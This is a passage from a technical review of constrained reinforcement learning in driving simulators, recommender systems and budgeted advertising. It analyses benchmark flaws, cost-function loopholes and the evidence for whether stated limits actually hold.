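In self-play, one policy controls every moving car in a simulated scene and learns from all of them at once. The best-known example is GigaFlow, a 2025 system that covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in ten days of training. It reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, though the traffic around it was made up of copies of itself.

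In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested whether such skill carries over to other traffic. They trained self-play policies with PPO and a reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road. In 1,000 crowded scenes from the Waymo data, these policies had almost no at-fault collisions with copies of themselves. The rate was about ten times as high when the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule-based model that follows its lane and keeps its distance, controlled the other cars. This higher rate did not fall steadily over 100 billion steps of experience. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened the gap between the two rates.

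The next table shows scores out of 100 in the crowded scenes. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise its score depends on comfort and lane position. A separate self-play policy controls the aggressive and cautious drivers, and the recorded drivers follow their original paths without reacting to the car.

| Planner | Copies of the self-play policy | Intelligent Driver Model | Aggressive drivers | Cautious drivers | Recorded drivers |
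|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 58.4 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| Rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 | 20.6 |
| Both combined | 59.4 | 48.5 | 64.0 | 47.6 | 41.7 |

The combined planner first evaluates 15 ways of following the lane at different speeds. If all of them would cause a collision, leave the road or fail to make progress, it takes the self-play policy's preferred actions and simulates each for one second before choosing. A shield works in the opposite order, letting the learned policy act first. The combined planner scored highest in nearly all settings, but it scored less than half the available points when driving among recorded drivers.

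Cautious traffic can be as hard to handle as aggressive traffic. The rule-based planner can't change lanes, so hesitant cars blocked it. In tests, a planner that drove cautiously collided slightly more often than one with a normal style, perhaps because hesitation in dense traffic leads to dangerous encounters. A policy that hesitates because of a strict cost limit could have the same problem.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) help explain why policies drive so well among copies of themselves. They trained self-play policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, giving each driver a random collision penalty between 0 and 1. In 49% of collisions, at least one driver had a penalty below 0.1, and the other driver's penalty made little difference. Avoiding a crash usually requires both drivers to cooperate, so a policy trained mostly among cooperative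 drivers may depend on their cooperation. In one common failure in CARLA, the policy pulled out to pass another car, met oncoming traffic and stopped. The oncoming car also stopped, and neither moved again.

Varied opponents can reduce this problem. GigaFlow, which also trained with random reward weights, collided in 0.43% of scenes in a simulator with rule-based traffic. In the same simulator, the collision rate was 0.61% for recorded human driving and 2.20% for the better Tartu policy.

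### Test scenes that were not new

A policy can seem to drive well because its test scenes resemble or repeat its training scenes. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) found that the simulator MetaDrive can reuse training scenes in testing without warning. MetaDrive picks a scene by dividing the requested seed by the number of scenes in its pool and taking the remainder. With the default pool of 100, their test seeds of 10,000 to 10,019 gave scenes 0 to 19, which were also in the training set.

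In June 2026, Tetteh and Fleming reported enlarging the pool to 10,000 scenes as a solution. But 10,000 divided by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of zero, so the same seeds still select scenes 0 to 19. In September, they acknowledged in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) that all their MetaDrive tests used scenes from the training pool. They couldn't measure the overlap because they hadn't recorded which scenes the policies met in training. To keep training and test scenes separate, a team has to reserve part of the pool for testing.

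Both papers study an addition to PPO-Lagrangian that uses CLIP, a model that scores how closely an image matches a sentence. The policy earns a bonus when the simulated view resembles descriptions of safe driving. Scores for descriptions of danger enter the multiplier update, which is meant to raise the penalty before a crash. In June, the addition appeared to cut the share of "catastrophic" episodes at MetaDrive's medium difficulty from 41% to 26%.

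For the September paper, Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic in each test scene and started a new simulator for every episode. The cost limit was 25, and episodes with a cost above 100 counted as catastrophic. The table shows the share of test episodes above each threshold.

| Difficulty | PPO-Lagrangian: over 25 | PPO-Lagrangian: over 100 | With CLIP: over 25 | With CLIP: over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
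| Easy | 18.0% | 14.0% | 38.7% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 32.8% | 26.0% | 36.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 39.2% | 31.6% | 26.0% | 19.4% |

The gain at medium difficulty disappeared, a gain appeared at hard difficulty, and the results at easy difficulty became much worse. The trained policies and the number of runs also changed, so the new test procedure may not be the only reason. The first paper attributes the earlier fall from 41% to 26% to the pool of 10,000 scenes, but the second attributes it to the pool of 100.

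The table also shows that PPO-Lagrangian broke even its soft constraint, an average cost limit of 25, at medium and hard difficulty. At hard difficulty, 31.6% of its episodes had a cost above 100, which is enough to put the average above 31.6. The same reasoning puts the average at medium difficulty above 26. The Waymo study leaves open whether its policies kept to their limit.

This version of MetaDrive doesn't end an episode when a car collides with something or leaves the road. A car may therefore reach a cost of 100 by staying off the road for a long time, so a catastrophic episode doesn't always involve a violent crash.

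### Same settings, different results

Tetteh and Fleming also trained two groups of policies with identical settings and the same four seeds. At hard difficulty, the groups' rates of catastrophic episodes still differed by 11.5 percentage points, nearly as much as the apparent benefit of CLIP, which was 12.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for that benefit, based on ten training runs per method, was 3.2 to 21.8 points, so the benefit is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

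Variation this large is a reason for caution about the other comparisons. Keswani and Bhattacharyya used four seeds per algorithm, and the earlier test of COX-Q in a driving simulator used only one run per scenario. More test episodes would measure the same few policies more precisely, but would not show how much a new training run would differ.

The explanation of how a method works also needs testing. In June, Tetteh and Fleming wrote that CLIP's danger scores rise before a collision and make the multiplier respond sooner. In September they tested this on a simulated racing track and found that none of the scores rose in the 40 steps before contact. They also recalculated the multiplier without the danger scores, and it never changed by more than 0.00036. An earlier rise in the multiplier therefore does not explain the lower cost at hard difficulty.

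### Low cost from standing still

Part of the improvement from adding CLIP to PPO-Lagrangian may have come from driving less, since a car that barely moves rarely crashes. At hard difficulty, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost but also very little reward, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian alone.

The racing track was a clearer case, because none of the policies completed even one of the route's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. Across six methods, average cost rose almost in proportion to distance travelled, with a correlation of 0.98. The choice of baseline could also reverse the result. The CLIP version had catastrophic episodes 8.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a PPO-Lagrangian baseline with closely matched settings and 18.3% for one with different settings.

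Some of the Waymo and nuPlan results have the same weakness, because the policy with the lower cost also drives less of the route. Keswani and Bhattacharyya recommend PPO-Lagrangian with the predictor when low cost matters most. When they moved it from nuPlan to Waymo scenes, the predictor cut its cost from 3.49 to 1.45, but also cut the average share of the route covered from 73% to 37%. Driving studies should therefore report progress alongside cost, or compare costs only between policies that travel equally far.

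### Comparing a limit with a penalty

These studies can't show whether a cost limit works better than a well-designed reward. Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared constrained algorithms only with one another, while Jaeger and colleagues compared CaRL with two planners that use other rewards and with a rule-based planner. CaRL trained on about 80 times as many samples in CARLA as each constrained policy did on the Waymo scenes. The simulators, the policies' inputs and the measures of success also differed.

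In the racing experiment, plain PPO ended training with an average cost of 269 and PPO-Lagrangian with 56, both above the limit of 25. The limit evidently reduced cost, but the two methods used different training settings, and neither produced a policy that could complete the first stage of the route.

A fair comparison would use the same network, scenes and amount of training for both approaches, and tune the penalty as carefully as the limit. It would repeat the training many times and compare crash rates between policies that make equal progress. It would also need several kinds of traffic. On nuPlan with reactive cars, CaRL scored 90.6, but Distelzweig and colleagues report that the rule-based planner in their combination scored 92.1 by itself. A test that simple lane-following nearly solves can't show which training method handles difficult traffic better.

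### A human ready to take over

On a real road, the crashes that a policy learns from in simulation would injure people. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, with a human supervisor who could take control at any time. Their method has neither a cost limit nor a designed reward. It learns from the interventions:

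1. The policy drives until the supervisor takes over.
2. The system records what the supervisor did and what the policy would have done in the same situation.
3. A critic learns to give the supervisor's action a value of 1 and the policy's action a value of −1.
4. The critic extends these values to situations in which nobody intervened, by relating each state to the next.
5. The policy learns to choose actions with higher values.

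The vehicle trained for 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, or about 2.8 hours. At first it behaved almost at random and the supervisor took over often. Interventions fell, then rose again at about 50,000 steps, when the team introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete its training route unaided. It also handled an obstacle, a parked vehicle and a busy junction on a second route. The paper gives no count of collisions or near misses on the real roads, and testing one vehicle on one campus is too limited to establish a crash rate.

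The same team measured safety during training in MetaDrive, where every collision had a cost of 1. Their unsupervised baseline, DSAC, had a total cost of about 7,440 over a million steps. With a human supervisor, the new method had a total cost of 32 over 50,000 steps, about a twelfth as much per step. The supervisor controlled the car for about 30% of those steps.

Most of that safety seems to come from the supervisor, not the algorithm. Three other methods with a human in control had totals between 34 and 56. In tests without a supervisor, the new method reached its destination in 83% of drives and averaged 0.31 collisions per drive, compared with 77% and 0.47 for DSAC. A policy trained only to imitate recorded human driving had the fewest collisions, 0.12 per drive, but it never reached its destination.

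A supervisor does much the same job as a shield, but uses human judgement instead of a formal model. The protection is limited by the supervisor's attention and reaction time, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that constant supervision is a heavy burden. The protection also ends when the supervisor leaves the car, so the policy must have learned to drive safely by then.

### From research to cars in service

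Papers by company researchers do not necessarily describe what the company's cars use. Two of the researchers behind the self-play benchmark are employed at Bosch's AI research centre, for example, but the benchmark's combined planner is a baseline for other researchers. In the paper, the planner is tested only in simulation, and the team's test environment does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs. Mobileye's published safe-distance rules can check any planner, so readers can't tell from them whether the planner was trained with reinforcement learning.

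Sisask and colleagues intend to put a self-play policy on a real vehicle in Tartu, but they judge that it still collides and leaves the road too often. Their simulator also gives the policy perfect information about every nearby vehicle, whereas a real car must handle hidden objects and false detections.

### What the cost leaves out

The Waymo and nuPlan study does not penalize running a red light, forcing another driver to brake or blocking a junction. It penalizes hitting a pedestrian the same as clipping the edge of the road, at any speed. The collision penalty in the Tartu simulator grows with speed and is three times as high at 20 m/s as at a standstill. As noted earlier, though, a higher penalty for collisions can teach a car to leave the road instead.

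Even a cost function that covers the right rule can miss some violations of it. The Tartu policies received a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, and some cars learned to go around it in the oncoming lane. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA, unlike the penalty, also counts a violation if the light turns red after the car has crossed the line but before it is fully inside the junction.

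A constrained algorithm would not have closed the loophole. If the designer counted each crossing of a red line as a cost and set the limit to zero, a car driving through red lights in the oncoming lane would still have a cost of zero and satisfy the hard constraint in every episode.

Omitted rules can also go unnoticed because the policy often seems to follow them. The team staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, where a line marked that the side-road car should give way. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the team hid the lines from both cars, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid the other car without learning who had priority, which works only if the other driver is equally willing to give way.

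The policy was just as inconsistent with pedestrians. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, it stopped in 39% of cases. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped before the crossing in 14% of cases, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. A cost function that counts only collisions assigns no penalty to passing close behind someone.

Sisask and colleagues suggest additional penalties for entering a junction on red and for failing to stop for a waiting pedestrian. Other rules are harder to quantify. The team has not found a general way to calculate whether a car gave way properly at a line, so they propose learning such behaviour from recordings of human drivers.

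## Do recommender systems keep to limits that protect users and creators?

Companies can test a recommender policy on a small share of real users, which is much harder to do with a car. Live tests show that a policy can raise watch time and some other user responses together, but they don't show that it kept each response above a stated minimum. A live study at the video platform Kuaishou included minimums in its problem statement but not in its algorithm. Research on creator exposure, harmful content and new items relies on recorded data and simulation.

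### What designers limit

Researchers have written limits for recommender systems in several ways:

- **Likes, shares and comments:** the expected total per session must reach a minimum.
- **Exposure:** items that are already popular may receive at most a set share of recommendations.
- **Health and wellbeing:** a user may see only so much risky content.
- **New items:** the system may try them only while its overall performance stays close to that of the existing system.

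Creators depend on exposure. Wu (2022) warns in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* that systematic differences in exposure can deprive marginalised groups of economic opportunities and reinforce stereotypes.

### Rare responses and constant watch time

Most views give a recommender no feedback except watch time. In KuaiRand, a public dataset of 68 million views from a short-video app, users liked the video in one of every 62 views, commented in one of every 416 and gave a "hate" response in one of every 2,100.

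Comments and hate responses are so rare that their rates are hard to measure and even harder to improve. If views are independent, estimating the comment rate to within 1% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 16 million views. Estimating the rate of hate responses as precisely takes about 81 million views, more than the dataset contains.

Adding the responses into a single reward makes the problem worse. Suppose watch time typically varies by 10 seconds from one view to the next and a like adds 1 to the reward. A video that is one percentage point more likely to earn a like adds 0.01 to the expected reward, a thousandth of the typical variation in watch time. Giving likes a larger weight strengthens the signal but also amplifies the noise in the likes.

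### Kuaishou's two stages

Kuaishou's CMDP, described at the start, maximises total watch time subject to a minimum total for every other response. In 2023, Cai and colleagues proposed to solve it in two stages, with a separate critic for each response throughout:

1. For each response other than watch time, train an auxiliary policy that maximises that response alone.
2. Train the main policy to maximise watch time while staying close to every auxiliary policy.

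The second stage replaces the original constraints with limits on distance:

maximise E[ A(s, a) ] subject to KL( π ‖ πᵢ ) ≤ εᵢ for every auxiliary policy πᵢ

Here A(s, a) is the advantage in watch time of showing video a to a user in state s, and KL is the same measure of distance between policies that CPO uses. With one auxiliary policy, the solution has the form

π(a|s) ∝ πᵢ(a|s) × exp( A(s, a) / λ )

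The main policy starts from the auxiliary policy's probabilities and raises them for videos that keep users watching. Increasing λ keeps the main policy closer to the auxiliary policy and reduces the influence of watch time. If there are several auxiliary policies, the main policy starts from a weighted geometric average of their probabilities.

### Where the minimum went

Suppose the system must choose between a likeable video, which 5% of viewers like, and a gripping one, which 1% like. The auxiliary policy shows the likeable video 80% of the time. The gripping video's advantage in watch time is 1 unit higher than the likeable video's. The platform wants at least 4 likes per 100 views.

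| λ | Views given to the likeable video | Likes per 100 views | Minimum of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35% | 2.4 | broken |
| 1 | 60% | 3.4 | broken |
| 10 | 78% | 4.1 | met |

The formula doesn't include the minimum of 4 likes, so the algorithm can't identify which rows are acceptable. A Lagrangian method would compare the measured likes with the minimum and raise λ if they fell short. Kuaishou's team instead set λ by hand and used the same value for every response, which they considered more practical in a production system.

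In an earlier account of the work, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022) explain in a footnote that they fixed the multiplier because the required constraint level was hard to specify in practice. Without a stated level, the multiplier is just a fixed penalty weight.

Limiting how far the main policy can move from the auxiliary policy could in theory guarantee a minimum like rate. If the average KL divergence between them is at most ε, the like rate for a single recommendation is at most √(ε/2) below the auxiliary policy's rate in the same states. But guaranteeing a drop of no more than 0.1 percentage points would require an ε of 0.000002, which leaves almost no room to optimize the main policy for watch time.

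A larger λ also did not reliably protect the other responses. Cai and colleagues tried five values from 0.00001 to 0.1 on recorded data. Those responses did best at 0.0001 and got worse on either side. The team's explanation is that overly strong constraints interfere with learning.

### The live test

The live test compared the learned policies with the platform's default, a supervised model that ranks videos by predicted responses. According to the 2022 version, 80% of users kept the default and each of four learned policies served 5%. The policies trained for a couple of days, after which the team froze them and measured one day of use. The 2023 version reports these changes relative to the default:

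| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO with a fixed multiplier | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Auxiliary policy for interactions | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage method | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The team treats a change of 0.1% in watch time or 1% in interactions as significant. By that standard, the two-stage method beat the default on watch time, shares and downloads. It also beat RCPO on shares and downloads, but its leads over RCPO of 0.07 points in watch time and 0.69 points in comments were not significant.

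RCPO is a weak baseline here because this version never adjusts its multiplier and simply maximises watch time plus a fixed multiple of interactions. In 2022, Cai and colleagues had labelled the same row of figures "A3C", the name of a standard unconstrained algorithm. Their separate RCPO entry, which used two critics and also had a fixed multiplier, raised watch time by 0.283% and reduced shares by 1.075%. The two-stage method therefore did better than two fixed weightings, but this test didn't compare it with an algorithm that enforces a limit.

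If the constraints required each type of response to match the default, the two-stage policy fell short on comments, although by less than the team considers significant. The live system also merged shares, downloads and comments into one yes-or-no signal, so a rise in shares could hide a fall in comments. In the 2022 version, this signal has a discount factor of zero, so the auxiliary policy accounted for only the response to the next video, whereas the CMDP sets a minimum for the whole session.

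The 2022 version also says that shares and comments "could be sacrificed mildly". A loss of 0.6% may well be mild, but no numerical limit was set in advance, so there was nothing for the test to pass or fail. It showed a favourable trade-off between average results.

The result is also old. The first two policies in the table have the same figures in both versions, so that part of the test took place in 2022 or earlier. Kuaishou put the method into full production, but a one-day test from that time is weak evidence of how it would perform with today's users and videos. The 2026 paper on the notification system of Douyin, a comparable platform, also describes a weight that operators set by hand and reports average effects.

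### A cap on popular items

In *Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) built a numerical limit on recommendations of popular films into their algorithm and measured whether it held. They used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, and counted the 20% of films with the most exposure as popular. Each recommendation of a popular film has a cost of 1. If popular films may receive at most α exposures for each exposure of a less popular film, they can make up at most α / (1 + α) of all recommendations. With α = 2/3, the cap is 40%.

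The team trained the policy with CPO, using one critic for clicks and another for the cost. The table covers the first 20 recommendations per user on two versions of the dataset, one with 100,000 ratings and the other with one million. Quality is a standard ranking score out of 100 that is higher when films the user later chose appear near the top.

| Cap on popular films | 100K: popular share | 100K: quality | 1M: popular share | 1M: quality |
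|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.9% | 9.3 | 91.7% | 6.4 |
| 80% | 65.5% | 7.1 | 71.4% | 5.1 |
| 40% | 36.9% | 2.9 | 61.4% | 3.5 |

A cap of 100% allows any recommendation, so the first row shows what is in effect an unconstrained policy. The 80% cap held on both datasets. The 40% cap held on the smaller dataset, where ranking quality fell by more than two-thirds, but on the larger one popular films received 61% of recommendations. That result contradicts Ge and colleagues' description of the method as a way to make sure that the fairness requirement is always satisfied. Discounting, which gives early recommendations more weight, doesn't explain the excess, because popular films' share was just as high among the first five recommendations.

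A cap on a group also doesn't control how the rest of the exposure is divided. Ge and colleagues imagine two popular items, A and B, and two unpopular ones, C and D. Even if a rule gives each group one of every two places, C will stay invisible if D attracts more clicks, because the system will keep choosing D. They address this by updating the groups as exposure changes, so that D eventually counts as popular and loses its protected place.

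In a simulation of 400 successive recommendations, their policy kept learning under these changing labels. It ended with a lower share of popular films and more even exposure than a method that re-ranks a fixed list and updates the labels only every 100 recommendations. Its share of popular films also fluctuated more, so checking the cap at one moment could give a different result from checking the average.

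Exposure remained highly unequal among individual films. In the shorter test on the larger dataset, the Gini index was still 88% under the tightest cap. The index is 0% when all films receive equal exposure and approaches 100% when one film receives all of it.

A separate check can enforce such rules outside the learned policy, as a shield does for a car. In *FAIRGate* (2026), an AI agent chooses among rules such as a minimum for little-known items or a cap on concentration, and a validator then decides whether the system may deliver the repaired list. The agent can also leave the list unchanged when the information about the items is inadequate. The paper notes that fairness across one set of labels, such as genre, is only part of fairness.

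### Limiting the worst sessions

A recommender system can meet a limit on average harm even if a few sessions are very bad, just as a self-driving car can meet one despite a few crashes. For example, if 95 sessions in 100 each contain one video that poses a health risk and the other five each contain 41, the average is only 3 per session.

*Building Healthy Recommendation Sequences for Everyone* (Singh, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), maximises positive feedback while constraining users' cumulative exposure to health risk. The constraint uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of cases. In the example, CVaR is 41 at α = 5%, so the policy would meet a limit of 10 on the average but exceed the same limit on CVaR.

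A policy can learn under such a limit because CVaR has a convenient form:

CVaR(X) = min over ν of ( ν + E[ max(0, X − ν) ] / α )

where X is the total exposure in a session. Training can adjust the threshold ν along with the policy and penalise only the exposure above it. The main difficulty is data, since only one session in twenty contributes to the part that matters.

In a simulated test on personalised advertising, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) applied a CVaR constraint to the number of clicks from each user over 15 steps. The paper reports the usual trade-off, with fewer clicks on average than unconstrained learning but better results in the worst cases. The worst cases were users who clicked little, not users who came to harm, so the test supports the mathematics more than the health application.

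CVaR limits how bad the worst 5% of sessions are, but it doesn't account for whether the same users are in that 5% every day. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) start from the related problem that the best policy for a population can be bad for some individuals. They define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened under a different decision. Logs don't contain the second outcome, so any limit on this kind of harm depends on assumptions about it.

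Recommenders can also learn what each person needs to avoid. *SafeCRS* (2026) takes this approach with recommenders that converse with users through a large language model. The model learns first from examples of safe recommendations, then through reinforcement learning that scales each reward separately, which helps keep one reward from dominating the others. Most of the improvement came from the examples, with smaller gains from reinforcement learning. In an audit of 150 cases, human raters also perceived substantially fewer safety violations. The raters judged lists of recommendations, which gives more direct evidence of safety than click counts but doesn't show how users fared.

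### Trying new items safely

A recommender that shows only familiar items can't learn whether people like a new song or video, and new creators don't get seen. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, studied how to introduce new items while limiting any drop in performance. In their tests, a policy counts as safe if its expected reward is at least 95% of the existing policy's. This definition protects the platform's results but doesn't protect users from harmful content that earns clicks.

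The first method, Safe OPG, trains on half of the logged data and uses the other half to calculate a cautious lower bound on the new policy's reward. If the bound is below the limit, the method raises a Lagrange multiplier, which pulls the policy back towards choices that earned rewards in the past. The two halves are not fully independent, because results from the second half influence the policy through the multiplier.

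The lower bound counts new items as earning nothing, because the logs contain no rewards for them. Suppose the old policy earns 0.1 clicks per view and the bound is calculated from 250,000 views. If the new policy otherwise behaves like the old one, it can give new items only about 3.3% of views before it reaches the 95% limit. In simulated tests based on MovieLens, Safe OPG never broke the limit but hardly ever chose new films.

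The team's second method, DEPSUE, spreads learning over several deployments and lets a good one pay for a riskier one. The limit applies to the running average:

lower bound for deployment k + measured rewards of all earlier deployments > k × C

where C is the lowest acceptable reward. If C is 0.095 and the first deployment earned 0.105, the second need earn only 0.085. This is the cancellation described earlier, now between groups of users. It suits a platform's revenue, but the people served by the second deployment get a worse service than the limit suggests.

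Another test used Wikipedia articles in place of users and topic labels in place of items, with 8,000 familiar labels and 2,000 new ones. The table shows 30 training runs for each method. Reward is relative to the old policy, and a run violates the limit if the final policy's expected reward is below it.

| Method | Poor old policy: violations / reward / new items | Near-optimal old policy: violations / reward / new items |
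|---|---|---|
| Ordinary offline learning | 30 / 0.84 / 16.7% | 30 / 0.56 / 13.1% |
| Old policy, with 5% random new items | 0 / 0.99 / 5.0% | 0 / 0.98 / 5.0% |
| DEPSUE, one deployment | 0 / 1.09 / 9.1% | 0 / 1.04 / 1.1% |
| DEPSUE, five deployments | 0 / 1.03 / 10.8% | 2 / 0.97 / 2.4% |

Ordinary offline learning failed every time because its reward model overestimated items it had little data on. DEPSUE did well when the old policy was poor. But when the old policy was already good, a simple rule with no learning algorithm, which showed random new items in 5% of cases, gave those items twice as much exposure as DEPSUE with five deployments, earned slightly more and never broke the limit.

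Search and ranking researchers use a similar definition of safety. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) defines a new ranking policy as safe if it performs at least as well as the one in production. Gupta points out that earlier guarantees of this kind fail when users don't click as the model assumes, and proposes a method whose guarantee holds however users behave. Even so, if the production system already harms users, a new policy that only matches it still counts as safe.

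### Why offline tests can miss violations

Most of these studies judge a new policy from records of an old one. The usual method gives more weight to recorded choices that the new policy would make more often. Cai and colleagues used a common version:

score = Σ w r / Σ w, where w = min( c, π(a|s) / π_old(a|s) )

Here r is the recorded response and c is a ceiling on the weights. The ceiling prevents a single view from counting as thousands, which would make the estimate very noisy, but it also biases the estimate towards the old system's behaviour.

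Suppose the old system showed provocative videos in 1% of views, and 5% of those views led to a hate response, compared with 0.1% for other videos. A new policy shows provocative videos half the time, so its true hate rate is 2.55%. The correct weight for each recorded provocative view is 50. If the cap c is 10, the estimated rate is 0.92%, so the policy passes a 1% limit even though its true rate is more than twice that.

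The score is also an average per view, whereas a CMDP limits the total per session. If a policy makes sessions 10% longer and the hate rate stays the same, users give 10% more hate responses per session, but the score doesn't change.

The choice of score can change the conclusion. Cai and colleagues scored their policies on KuaiRand with the clipped weights and with discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which rewards a policy for ranking well-received videos near the top. The changes are relative to a policy that imitates the old system. The Pareto method looks for a policy that no other policy beats on every response.

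| Method | Likes: clipped weights | Likes: DCG | Hate: clipped weights | Hate: DCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO, one critic | +12.6% | +0.5% | +28.1% | +2.5% |
| RCPO, separate critics | +11.0% | −3.8% | −8.5% | −7.4% |
| Pareto | −4.9% | 0.0% | −57.0% | +3.8% |
| Two-stage method | +18.8% | +1.9% | −18.8% | −1.2% |

Separate critics reduced hate responses under both scores, which supports the argument about rare signals. But the Pareto method more than halved hate responses under one score and increased them under the other. A platform that caps hate responses couldn't tell from these figures whether the Pareto policy would stay under the cap. The two-stage method improved on the imitation policy in every column, though the gains were much smaller under DCG.

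Weighting can't recover users' responses to videos that the old system never showed. The KuaiRand test avoided this problem by using only the 150 most viewed videos out of more than ten million, so it can't show how a policy would treat little-known creators.

### Users who change in response

Logs also record how users behaved under the old system. A new policy may change what users want, and therefore how often they like, share or complain. In a simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a recommender learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that later ones catering to their polarised tastes would succeed more consistently. A limit on complaints might not have stopped this, since users who have come to prefer extreme content have less reason to complain about it.

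*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a recommender that never shows harmful items, but whose users can reject its suggestions and find such items elsewhere. The best policy when tastes are fixed differs drastically from the best policy when recommendations change them. A cost that counts only harmful recommendations would be zero for both policies, even if one left users more inclined to look for harmful content.

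Designers can train a model of how users' tastes shift and reject policies whose predicted shifts are too large. But the model learns from the same logs as the recommender, so it is least reliable for the new policies that most need checking. A gradual live test that keeps some users on the old system for months would give better evidence than one day of clicks.

### Do clicks and likes measure wellbeing?

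Likes and shares are useful because users produce them unprompted and a platform can count them within minutes, but they are weak measures of wellbeing. A user may share a video out of anger, comment to correct it or like it out of habit. If someone is worse off after two hours in the app, the platform may record only the watch time.

Kuaishou's model uses watch time as the reward. Cai and colleagues justify this choice by describing attention as a scarce resource for which companies compete. That is a sound commercial reason, but a constraint that sets a minimum for likes cannot then protect a user who watches too much. More likeable videos may even lengthen the session.

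Patania, Papini and Ognibene address overuse with a recommender that has one module for engagement and another that discourages excessive sessions. They tested it on simulated users who differed in impulsiveness and found fewer signs of addiction than with a system that maximises engagement. Their user model comes from neuroscience, so it has a better basis than an arbitrary simulator, but it is still a theory of how people respond. Only a live test that asked users how they felt could confirm the benefit, and users are likely to answer surveys even less often than they click "like".

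Some protections can be measured directly, without a proxy. If a user chooses to stop after an hour a day, the app can count the minutes exactly and a filter can enforce the limit for that user every day. A filter can also block a topic that a user has asked not to see, provided the platform labels its videos correctly. The learned policy only has to work within these hard constraints.

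## Do budget limits hold when the policy spends money, messages or computing power?

A limit on money or messages can hold in every run, because software can count each unit and block the next one when the budget is gone. This software can be separate from the learned policy, which then has to get as much value as possible from the budget. Limits on computing power are harder to enforce exactly, because traffic can surge without warning. A required return on spending is even harder to enforce, because it depends on whether customers buy, which a cap can't control.

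### Why spending is easier to limit than collisions

A platform controls its own payments, whereas a shield on a car has to predict what other drivers will do. In many advertising auctions, the winner pays the highest competing bid, which is never more than the winner's own bid. So if an advertiser has $3 left, the platform can keep any policy, however badly trained, from overspending by limiting the total of all pending bids to $3.

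Spending also accumulates, so the right bid depends on how much money is left. Adding the remaining budget to the state, as Castellano and colleagues did with damage, lets a policy bid differently with $3 left than with $300. The budget can also change. *HALO* (Dong, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the shopping platform Shopee, reports that about a third of advertising campaigns have their budget or required return changed within a day.

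A campaign can stay within its budget and still waste money. If it spends everything by 10 a.m., it misses any better opportunities in the evening. Most of the systems below therefore combine a limit with a way of deciding where or when to spend.

### Three users, three offers and $15

Suppose an app has $15 for coupons and can offer each of three users nothing, $5 or $10. The table shows the expected extra sales, in dollars, from each offer.

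| User | No coupon | $5 coupon | $10 coupon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 15 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Giving everyone $5 brings in $25 in sales. Giving A $5 and B $10 brings in $27, the most possible with a $15 budget. The app can find this split by setting one price per dollar of budget, which works like the multiplier in a Lagrangian method. For each user, it picks the offer with the highest sales minus the price times the coupon's value.

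| Price per dollar | A gets | B gets | C gets | Total spent | Extra sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | $5 | $5 | nothing | $10 | $21 |
| 1.00 | $5 | $10 | nothing | $15 | $27 |
| 0.50 | $10 | $10 | $5 | $25 | $35 |

With a million users the method is the same, and each decision needs only that user's estimates and the current price.

If the app sets the price too low, at 0.50, a cap still keeps spending within the $15 budget. A arrives first and takes $10, B gets the last $5 and C gets nothing. Sales are $25, which is $2 less than with the right price.

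Setting a price doesn't always make spending match the budget exactly. If the app had $20, it would need a price of 0.80, at which A's larger coupon and C's smaller one are both worth exactly what they cost. At a slightly lower price, the app would buy both and spend $25, so it needs a tie-breaking rule or a cap.

### Automated bidding

An advertiser who uses automated bidding gives the platform a budget B and sometimes a required return r, such as $2 of sales for every $1 spent. Each time a user opens a page with space for an advertisement, the platform bids on the advertiser's behalf. The task is to

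maximise Σ vᵢxᵢ subject to Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B and Σ vᵢxᵢ ≥ r Σ cᵢxᵢ

where vᵢ is the value of showing the advertisement at opportunity i, cᵢ is its price, and xᵢ is 1 if the bid wins and 0 otherwise.

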